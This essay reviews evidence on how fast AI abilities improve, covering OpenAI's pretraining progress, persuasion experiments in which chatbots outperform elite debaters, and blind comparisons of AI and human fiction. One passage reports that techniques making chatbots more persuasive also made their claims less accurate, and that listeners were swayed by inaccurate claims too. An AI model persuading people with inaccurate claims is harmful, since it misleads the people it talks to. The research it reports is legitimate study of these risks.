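OpenAI's recent surge may owe a lot to timing. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of the company's pretraining loss, which had begun to fall much faster around March. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this was mostly delayed progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs close together.

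gw does not claim to have proved this, only that other explanations should have to beat it. By AI Impacts' formula, catching up in this way is no discontinuity at all. To someone who looked only at the months after March, it would look like a dramatic acceleration.

Public releases can show a sudden jump even when research progresses steadily. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last, which matches the usual 14 points a year. If it shelves one model after a bad safety test, the next release will be 7 points better than the previous release, twice the normal step. Delaying a finished model for several months and improving it in the meantime has the same effect.

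Some of the gap between public and internal models is known. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that in early December Anthropic mentioned an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. (AECI scores run a few points higher than Epoch's.) At 29 points a year, the rate dprkay reads off METR's graph, the 6.9-point difference equals almost three months of progress.

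Pausing before a training run, by contrast, slows the real frontier as well, because the better model doesn't exist yet. Anyone who measures the pace of progress by comparing two public models' essays therefore needs to know when the developers finished each model, as well as when they released it.

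## Argument and persuasion: from below skilled debaters to above them

Researchers have tested skill at argument, which Epoch's index does not measure, in debates against people and in experiments that measure how far a message or a conversation changes someone's opinion. In 2019 the best machine debater lost to a human champion. By 2026 general-purpose chatbots changed opinions more than world-class debaters did, at least in typed conversation.

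### Project Debater

IBM began building Project Debater in 2012 to debate a human champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a chain of separate programs. Before any debate, software split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed the sentences by their words and the concepts they mentioned. When the organisers announced a motion, the system had fifteen minutes to prepare. It retrieved sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence, ranked them with neural networks, and sorted them into those for and against the motion. It added general arguments from a collection that people had written or edited, such as the point that banning something tends to create a black market. Then it removed repetitions, grouped similar arguments into paragraphs and fitted the paragraphs into a template.

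For rebuttals, the system listed claims its opponent might make in advance of the speech. It then searched a transcript of the speech for these claims and answered those it found.

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued before a live audience in San Francisco that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. According to Business Standard's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), 79 percent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 13 percent disagreed. Afterwards the figures were 62 and 30 percent, so Natarajan won. Slonim and colleagues point out that the starting vote made his task easier, because he could win over 87 percent of the audience and Project Debater only 21 percent.

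Carville and Kahn (2019) reported in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* that the same audience thought it had learned more from the machine. According to VentureBeat (2019), more than 50 percent said they learned more from Project Debater, and about 20 percent said Natarajan. This was an early case of uneven skills, since the system had far more information than its opponent but used it less effectively.

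One debate is weak evidence, and Project Debater had done better in 2018, when it won one debate and nearly tied another, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. In a larger IBM test on 78 motions, crowd workers read and rated opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them. Project Debater scored clearly above every other automatic method, including one based on GPT-2, and significantly, though not far, below expert human debaters.

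Its worst mistakes came from misunderstanding the motion. In a debate on whether to increase the use of artificial insemination, it offered arguments about livestock. It also did badly when it had little to say. Its speeches totaled about 1,500 words on motions where it scored well and about 800 on motions where it scored badly.

Single neural networks of the GPT-2 type went on to overtake people, though they had scored worse than Project Debater in IBM's own test. Slonim and colleagues had thought a single neural network was an implausible way to build a debating system. They argued that chess and Go lie in AI's "comfort zone", because a game has a clear winner and a program can learn by playing millions of times, and they thought debate lay outside it. A forecaster who extrapolated from Project Debater's yearly improvement would have been following the wrong technology.

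### Forum replies and short messages

OpenAI tested persuasion using ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Its models wrote replies to existing posts, and people rated how persuasive these replies and replies by Reddit users were. In its safety documents, OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, the chance that a random reply from the model is rated more persuasive than a random human one. GPT-3.5, from 2022, was at the 38th percentile. In September 2024 o1-mini was at the 77th, and the full o1 model later reached the high 80s. The smaller o3-mini, released in January 2025, was at the 82nd. OpenAI treats anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

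If these percentiles are treated as win rates, GPT-3.5 was 85 Elo points below the typical Reddit user and o1-mini was 210 points above, a gain of 295 points in about two years. But GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, scored about the same as the first o1 models, so the reasoning training that greatly improved results in competition mathematics seems to have done little for persuasion. The human standard was also modest, since Reddit users are not experts. And the raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, which may differ from whether it would have changed their minds.

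Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford, has led much of the work that measures changes of opinion directly. In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 short messages on American political issues. They recruited 25,982 Americans, who read one message by a model or by a human researcher, or none at all, and then gave their opinion on a 100-point scale. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the average effect was roughly

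shift in opinion = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(*N* ÷ 37.9)

Under this formula, every doubling in size adds the same 0.87 points, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to two or from 100 billion to 200. Each further point therefore requires a much larger increase in size than the last. A model with 7 billion parameters persuaded people about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the best available. No model did significantly better than the human researchers.

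Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that might explain the larger models' advantage. The only reliable predictor of persuasiveness was whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Length, emotional language and readability did not explain the advantage. When the researchers controlled for coherence, relevance and arguing the assigned side, model size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so the researchers expected even larger models to be only slightly more persuasive in single messages.

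GPT-4 was also more persuasive overall than political consultants, who may be better propagandists than researchers are. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by consultants about vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportations. GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.0 points further than the consultants' when they argued for a position and 2.4 points further when they argued against it. The advantage was concentrated in messages that favoured the political right. When messages favoured the left, the consultants were about as persuasive as GPT-4. The study covered only three issues, so it is hard to say how far the result extends.

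*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and differences in the model, the subject and the form of the exchange together accounted for most of that variation. An average over several years of models and formats is a poor guide to how persuasive the best model is in conversation, where most of the later progress took place.

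### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52 percent. The differences in points imply that each model's messages moved people by about 7 points. The limit on how much a single message can persuade may therefore be real, and conversation may be a way to exceed it.

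Across all the models, ten times more computation in pretraining brought a gain of 1.59 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger difference between two versions of one model, GPT-4o, that were the same size but had different post-training. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. In the experiment that included both, the average effects were:

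| Model | Points moved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 |
| Grok 3 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about twelve times as much computation as GPT-4o, but Grok 3 was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. A forecast based on computation alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

The researchers also tried to train models directly to persuade. They built a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion, and had the chatbot write at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August version of GPT-4o. It helped the leading models much less, by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models'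 drafts are too similar for selecting among them to help much.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point of opinion change. Facts mattered more, and of the eight instructions that the researchers gave the models, telling them to provide information and evidence worked best. It was 27 percent more effective than simply telling them to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change.

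The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI, where several of the researchers work, cautions that this doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model that has to produce more and more claims may run out of reliable ones. Either way, a listener who can't check the model's claims may count the inaccurate ones in its favor too.

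### A hundred formal debates

In all these experiments, the models spoke to someone who had no stake in winning. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates. Each debate had six turns, and five people judged it without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2 percent, a lead of 8 Elo points, and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants by average score.

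With only 100 debates, the true win rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but the model was clearly in the middle of a group of skilled people. The judges rated it higher than its opponents for clarity, confidence and formality, and about equal for evidence, originality and persuasiveness. A sudden jump would skip this kind of intermediate result. These debates are also the closest match to a proper test of argument, because the opponents could answer back.

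### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which was first published in June and revised in November. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that cover 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to lead with information.

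In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British political proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. They then talked for about fourteen minutes with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated.

The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed over four rounds, and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising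 firm, whose careers typically included about 10,000 conversations. On the 100-point scale, and compared with the control group, the results were:

| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the coaching and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance.

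The AI's lead over the same debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment, before coaching, to 4.1 in the second, after coaching. This is a fairer comparison than the half-point drop in the table, where the last lead comes from the second experiment alone but the others pool three experiments.

The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger with people who initially disagreed, the group campaigners most want to reach. This may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

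### Speed and the number of claims

The second experiment also tested whether the AI was ahead because its replies were longer and faster. A typical reply from a debater had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The researchers ran a version of the AI that averaged 51 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before each one. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points.

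The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell much less. Across the groups of people and versions of AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, the remaining difference in persuasion between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the AI was more persuasive largely because it supplied more information per conversation.

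That probably explains most of the result. But length, speed and the number of claims all fell together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Coaching also added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, an increase of 54 percent, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about twelve and only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. The debaters evidently made more persuasive claims, or did something else useful that a count of claims misses.

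The extra claims also had diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim, well below the 0.30 in the Levers study. The average adult already needs about 75 seconds to read a 294-word reply, so a future model can't gain much by writing even longer ones. It would need to make better claims, or get better at choosing the ones that matter to the person it is talking to.

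The interface made the gap in speed wider than it might be elsewhere. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side, and the debaters could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be quicker, and so would anyone speaking aloud. At 150 words a minute, a person says about 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater took to produce 54. A spoken debate with fixed time limits would remove most of the AI's advantage in speed, and the tie suggests that the contest might then be close.

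### Donations, and opinions months later

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they donated. Participants received a £1 bonus and discussed giving some of it to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently done best in the earlier experiments, or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more, nearly three times the increase.

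The canvassers knew this cause well and earned £140 an hour, which makes the comparison fairer. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small decision, and street fundraisers normally work face to face and ask for regular payments.

In September 2026, about ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others, the researchers contacted the participants again. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound, and this time the researchers found no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave. In the Levers study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. The effect of a single conversation therefore seems to fade over a year or so, whoever conducts it, but nobody knows whether the effect of repeated conversations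 would last longer.

### What "far above" means here

Elite debaters moved opinion 1.4 points further than professional canvassers did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After coaching, the debaters led the canvassers by 2.8 points, and the AI led the debaters by 4.1. The AI's lead was larger than the debaters' lead both times, so it meets the earlier definition of "far above" human ability, at least for changing opinions in typed conversation.

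The AI's lead is also large compared with the differences among individual people. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation between persuaders, after removing chance variation, at about 0.7 points. The AI's lead over elite debaters would then be more than six standard deviations, so no living debater should be able to match it. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same analysis.

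The figure of 0.7 is very uncertain, however. For the elite debaters alone, the statistical method returned a spread of zero, which can't be literally true, so the researchers substituted the figure for all groups combined. Each debater had only about 18 conversations. If the change in opinion varies by 20 points from one conversation to the next, which is a guess, a debater's average is uncertain by nearly 5 points either way. Real differences of one or two points between debaters would be almost invisible under that much noise. The paper also estimates that 0.09 percent of the tournament's best performers would beat the AI, which implies a spread of about two points in that group. The result depends heavily on which figure is right:

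| Spread between debaters | AI's lead in standard deviations | Debaters better than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 6.6 | Practically none |
| 2 points | 2.3 | About 1 in 90 |
| 3 points | 1.5 | About 1 in 16 |

In absolute terms the lead is modest on any of these assumptions. If we again guess that the variation between conversations is 20 points, a random conversation with the AI would change an opinion more than one with an elite debater about 56 percent of the time. That is a lead of about 45 Elo points, far smaller than the gap between a chess program and a grandmaster. The result depends so much on the listener that even a far better persuader changes an opinion more only slightly more often. A campaign that talks to a million people would still notice a difference of 4.6 points, though someone who talks to the AI once might not find it remarkably persuasive.

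### Typed chats with paid strangers

The experiments favoured the AI in several ways. Everyone communicated in writing, while elite debaters train to speak. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so they couldn't draw on the trust that a friend, a doctor or a local politician may have. Participants were paid, and few people outside a study would spend fourteen minutes discussing the pension age with a stranger. In mass persuasion, getting people's attention may matter more than the arguments themselves.

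The debaters and the AI each talked to a lone member of the public and never to each other, so no one argued the other side. An opponent could have challenged doubtful claims, and with 37 claims in one conversation, some were probably doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. If nobody checks it, a wrong statistic can change an opinion as well as a right one, whereas a philosopher or a judge would count an unsupported claim against the speaker. These results therefore measure persuasion more directly than they measure good argument.

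### Was it a jump?

No one has tested successive models against the same debaters under the same rules. The tests differ in almost every respect:

| Period | Task | Human side | Measure | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Live speeches | A champion | Audience vote | Lost |
| 2022–2025 | A forum reply | Reddit users | Rated persuasiveness | From the 38th percentile to the 80s |
| 2024 | A short message | Researchers and consultants | Change of opinion | Level or slightly ahead |
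| Model from 2024 | A written debate | Experienced debaters | Judges' verdicts | Won 51.2% |
| 2025–2026 | A typed conversation | Elite debaters | Change of opinion | 4.6 points ahead |

It is therefore impossible to calculate a yearly rate for the whole period, which AI Impacts' formula requires. Even scores on the same 100-point scale are not comparable between years. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points in the Levers study, and the AI in the later experiments moved it by about 13 on average. But the later experiments used ten issues instead of 707, and the models were always told to lead with information, so these changes could account for the entire difference.

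Still, AI's results improved even though its human opponents generally got stronger over time, so the improvement is real. It was also fast. In 2022, GPT-3.5 was less persuasive than the typical Reddit user, and by the experiments that began in October 2025, AI was ahead of world-class debaters. Chess programs took decades to make comparable progress. But some models performed at levels in between, including one that finished sixth of 21 in formal debates, so AI seems to have moved through the human range quickly rather than skipped it.

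It may also contain a smaller jump. The two versions of GPT-4o differ by 3.50 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points that later separated ordinary people from elite debaters. If the two scales are roughly comparable, one company's changes to post-training over seven months produced a gain about as large as the gap between an average person and an elite debater. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, the same gain would have required about 160 times more computation. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation behind leading models grows four- or fivefold a year, so that increase would have taken more than three years. Subtracting the seven months that actually passed puts the newer version between two and a half and three years ahead of that pace.

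That would be a large step for this field, though far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The estimate is probably too high, because the calculation treats growth in computation as the only earlier source of progress, and post-training had been improving too. OpenAI also released other versions of GPT-4o between August and March, and some may have had intermediate persuasiveness.

Speed was worth about 4 points in the 2026 experiments. If it is worth as much to a weaker model, a model that matched the uncoached debaters' 8.3 points would have scored about 4 without it, slightly less than an ordinary person. AI could therefore have drawn level with elite debaters while it was still a mediocre persuader at human speed. That would make the overtaking earlier but not more sudden, because speed would have helped at every level of ability, not only once the model's judgement had caught up.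 Speed would be worth less to a model that knew too few facts to fill its long replies, and in that case knowledge and speed would have grown in value together as the models improved.

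## Writing: how models compare with human authors, and what could carry them further

Researchers can test an argument by seeing whether it changes anyone's mind. A story or an essay has no single effect to measure, so researchers usually test writing by asking readers which of two passages is better. The answers depend heavily on who the readers are and how the model was trained.

### Imitating fifty authors

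*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describe the most careful blind comparison so far. The researchers recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. For each passage of 200 to 450 words, the writer received twenty excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions.

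The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised collection. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages the test was based on.

The 28 writers judged pairs of passages without knowing which was human, and never judged their own. College-educated readers with no training in writing judged them too. On the quality of the writing, the AI's results were:

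| Judges | AI method | AI wins by majority vote | Elo | AI's share of single votes | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 17.3% | −272 | 26.5% | −177 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 62% | +85 | 58% | +56 |
| General readers | Prompted | 56% | +42 | 57.4% | +52 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 68.9% | +138 | 70% | +147 |

(The single-vote figures for prompted models follow from published odds ratios. The majority votes of general readers come from 131 people, and the single votes from 516.)

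Fine-tuning raised the AI's rating among experts by 357 Elo points when measured by majority vote, but majority voting exaggerates the change. If each of three experts has a 26.5 percent chance of choosing the AI's passage, at least two of them will choose it only 17 percent of the time. The gain is 233 points when each vote is counted separately. The AI's final lead among experts is also uncertain, since its true share of individual votes could be from about 52 to 63 percent.

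Even so, the change is large, and it came from a different method rather than greater scale. The fine-tuned models were copies of GPT-4o, one of the models that lost when only prompted. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text, and the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81. The two rounds are not perfectly comparable, because the prompted round also included models from two other companies and twenty more authors. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared results author by author, with both kinds of reader combined, the AI's share of votes on quality rose for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13 percentage points.

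Fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by removing bad habits. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and clichés explained part of this. Training that cost $81 is unlikely to teach a model to write well from scratch, so GPT-4o had probably learned much of what it needed in pretraining, and its post-training as a polite assistant had hidden that ability. Gwern similarly argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that training on people's preferences makes a model's outputs sound alike and badly damages its creative writing.

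If that is right, this experiment is a good example for people who expect a jump, because the ability was already in the model and one inexpensive change brought it out. But the experiment doesn't show models passing the best authors. The human texts came from talented early-career writers imitating famous authors. The researchers could not use the famous authors' own passages, because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The summaries also set each passage's content, so neither the writers nor the models had to find a subject or plan a plot. All the models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models can do with prompting alone.

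General readers preferred the AI both times. In explaining their choices, they often mentioned that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the passage. They also agreed with one another much more often than general readers did.

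### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. Claude Opus 4.5 had picked five pieces of admired writing and written its own version of each, and readers chose the passage they preferred without knowing its source. More than 86,000 people took part, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54 percent preferred the AI's writing. That is a lead of 28 Elo points. The blog post *Problems with AI prose* gives the votes for each pair:

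| Human passage | Readers who preferred Claude's |
|---|---|
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |

These average 51 percent, not 54, perhaps because the post recorded the votes at a different time. Either way, Claude's lead comes entirely from the Sagan passage, since it averaged just under 48 percent on the other four. It is still remarkable that Claude roughly matched McCarthy and Le Guin, though it did so only over a few sentences.

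The choice of passages may have put the human writers at a disadvantage. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objected that the AI had selected them, that some were not especially good, and that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of them at once. FlowingData (2026), in *AI or human writing passages*, noted that such short passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long, and expected people to compare better in longer ones.

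*Problems with AI prose* compares the passages closely and prefers the human one every time. In Mantel's passage, each sentence gives a reason for the one before. Claude's version, about a man who writes letters that can be read in several ways, makes seven statements that do not support one another, which would be a serious weakness in an essay. But a commenter on the post admired the same seven sentences and argued that the passage has the layers of meaning it describes, so careful readers can evidently disagree about whether a paragraph has any logic.

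In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read doubts that such quizzes measure quality at all. Read suspects that people first guess which text is human and then prefer it, and that they often guess wrong because they mistake difficult writing for machine-made nonsense. In a 2024 study of poetry that Read cites, people correctly identified the author as human or AI only 46.6 percent of the time. If quiz-takers guessed equally badly and always chose the text they thought was human, the AI would win 53.4 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the New York Times result.

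Readers seem to favour writing they believe a person wrote. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 people, in which the same text got lower ratings when readers thought a machine had written it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect, but it had only about 250 readers, and they still gave the highest average rating to stories labelled as human-written.

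Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) discusses another study, co-written by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, that separated the effect of the author label from that of the text. The researchers gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three of them by ChatGPT, and told them who had written it, sometimes falsely. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a human had written, but they also found the stories ChatGPT had actually written more absorbing and better. Wrong guesses about authorship therefore can't fully explain the AI's success with general readers.

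Read's point also applies to the experts in the imitation experiment. They may have rejected prompted AI partly because they recognised its style, and fine-tuning removed the signs. Some of the 233-point gain might then have come from making the text harder to recognise as AI. We can't tell how much from the blind votes alone.

### Mark Lawrence's demons

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* on a test with eight stories about a demon, each around 350 words long. ChatGPT wrote four, and Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence, who have sold about 15 million books between them, wrote the others. The AI's stories had a higher average rating, and one of them came first. Readers could not tell which stories were ChatGPT's. Most were right about three stories and wrong about three, and they were nearly evenly split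 on the other two.

Lawrence had run a similar test two years earlier, when the human authors did better overall but some AI stories outscored some human ones. These two tests come closer than most evidence on writing to showing change over time. They suggest that ChatGPT overtook authors like these, at stories of this length, after a period when their scores overlapped. The comparison is rough because the tests used different stories and authors.

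With four stories on each side, one bad story could decide the average. Lawrence also stresses that the human authors were working outside their speciality, since they usually write long series. Votes fell from about 3,000 on the first story to 1,129 on the last, so readers who disliked what they were reading may have left before rating the rest.

Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* considers only one of the eight stories competent, and a human wrote it. In the winning AI story, a demon at a bus stop licks condensation "as if tasting the air for secrets". The post criticizes the story for not making clear what the demon is licking, and for piling up plums, brake lights and headphones to no purpose. It argues that careless readers reward prose that only looks good. But it finds most of the human stories just as bad, so its criticism of the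 AI story doesn't show that the human authors generally wrote better.

### Longer stories

In 2025, Lawrence expected people to beat models easily at writing stories of twenty thousand words, having recently read an AI-written book that was tolerable page by page but awful as a whole, because it was repetitive and its plot became incoherent. Models have improved a great deal since then.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The full set of 61,608 stories averaged 4,753 words per story. One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator spells out the theme.

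A simple classifier could separate human from AI stories with a score of 93 out of 100, using only the answers about plot, character and structure. AI stories over-explained their themes, kept to a single tidy plot and more often let the hero's own choice resolve it. Human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. The classifier did just as well when Russell and colleagues tested it on AI stories edited to improve their style, so the kind of fine-tuning that fixed GPT-4o's sentences may leave its plots unchanged.

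These differences are not faults, and many readers like a tidy plot. Russell and colleagues also found that human stories contained rarer combinations of choices, but this comparison slightly favors the human stories. They came from many authors, while the AI stories came from five models, so the human stories would have been more varied even if each model were as inventive as a typical author.

Prizes offer some evidence about whole books. The forum post *Award-Winning AIs* says that the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis cancelled publication of a fantasy novel after discovering that it was mostly AI-generated. The novel had already won the grand prize and the readers' award in the publisher's contest. If the second-hand account is accurate, judges and readers preferred a largely machine-written novel to human competitors' entries, although a person may have planned and edited it.

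Rumours alone do not show that a writer used AI. People accused a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the organisers examined drafts and time-stamped documents and cleared all the winners, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026).

Everyone knew that machines had written the stories in Unslop, a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reports a critic's first impression that the stories were not slop but "also not especially good", and adds that the same is true of much human fiction.

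There is even less evidence on full-length essays. Claude did best in the New York Times quiz against Sagan, whose passage was the only one of the five that explained something, but one short passage is weak evidence. Literature reviews are longer and closer to essays, and there experts preferred human drafts to GPT-5.2's by a wide margin, especially for how they organised the field. This fits the results for fiction, where models are better at writing individual paragraphs than at planning the whole piece.

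### The imitation ceiling

Some people expect progress in writing to slow down near the level of the best human authors, because models learn from human text. The argument for this supposed limit, the imitation ceiling, starts from the pretraining loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match what people write. If people finish the phrase "her eyes sparkled like" with "diamonds" 30 percent of the time, the model does best by giving "diamonds" a probability of 30 percent. A perfect predictor that sampled tokens at these probabilities would write as people do, with their clichés and mistakes. It could imitate Mantel if asked, but it would have no text better than the best human writing to imitate.

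Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He points out that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. To predict the results section of a paper, a model has to foresee what the scientist only had to observe and record. It also has to predict, word by word, a paragraph that its author may have spent a day writing. Making a spelling mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing both the correct spelling and that person's habits. Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding further ability long after a model could pass for a human writer.

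This argument is convincing about what a model may learn, but less so about what it will write. Yudkowsky himself compares the model to an actress playing someone who makes errors. She may know better, but she still makes the errors because the part requires them. A model that only predicted text would continue a mediocre novel with another mediocre chapter, even if it understood fiction better than any novelist. Models already predict the next word better than people do, but this has done little to improve their prose. To get writing above the human level, developers need a way to draw out the extra ability.

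### Averaging out mistakes

One way models could improve further requires no new training. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained language models on chess games between weak players. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500. By the Elo formula, it would score about 95 percent against the best of those players.

The improvement depends on how the model chooses its moves. At the usual "temperature" setting, it picks each move as often as players in its training games did. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most common one. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six mistakes. A model that copies the players' frequencies finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while one that always picks the most common move finds it every time, because only 10 percent of players make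 each mistake.

This works only if people make different mistakes. If 30 percent find the best move and 45 percent fall into the same trap, a model that always chooses the most popular move will fall into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a model surpassed the players it learned from only when their games were varied enough, and one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. They also proved that a model that copies the mixture of players, without favouring the common moves, cannot do better than the best of them. Even the successful model played only as well as an average chess player.

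Averaging can also combine different people's strengths. If one chess player understands openings and another understands endgames, and each plays at random elsewhere, the most common move in either phase will be the one chosen by the player who understands it. A model could likewise learn dialogue from writers who are good at it and plotting from others, and write a better novel than any of them, if it can make the parts fit together.

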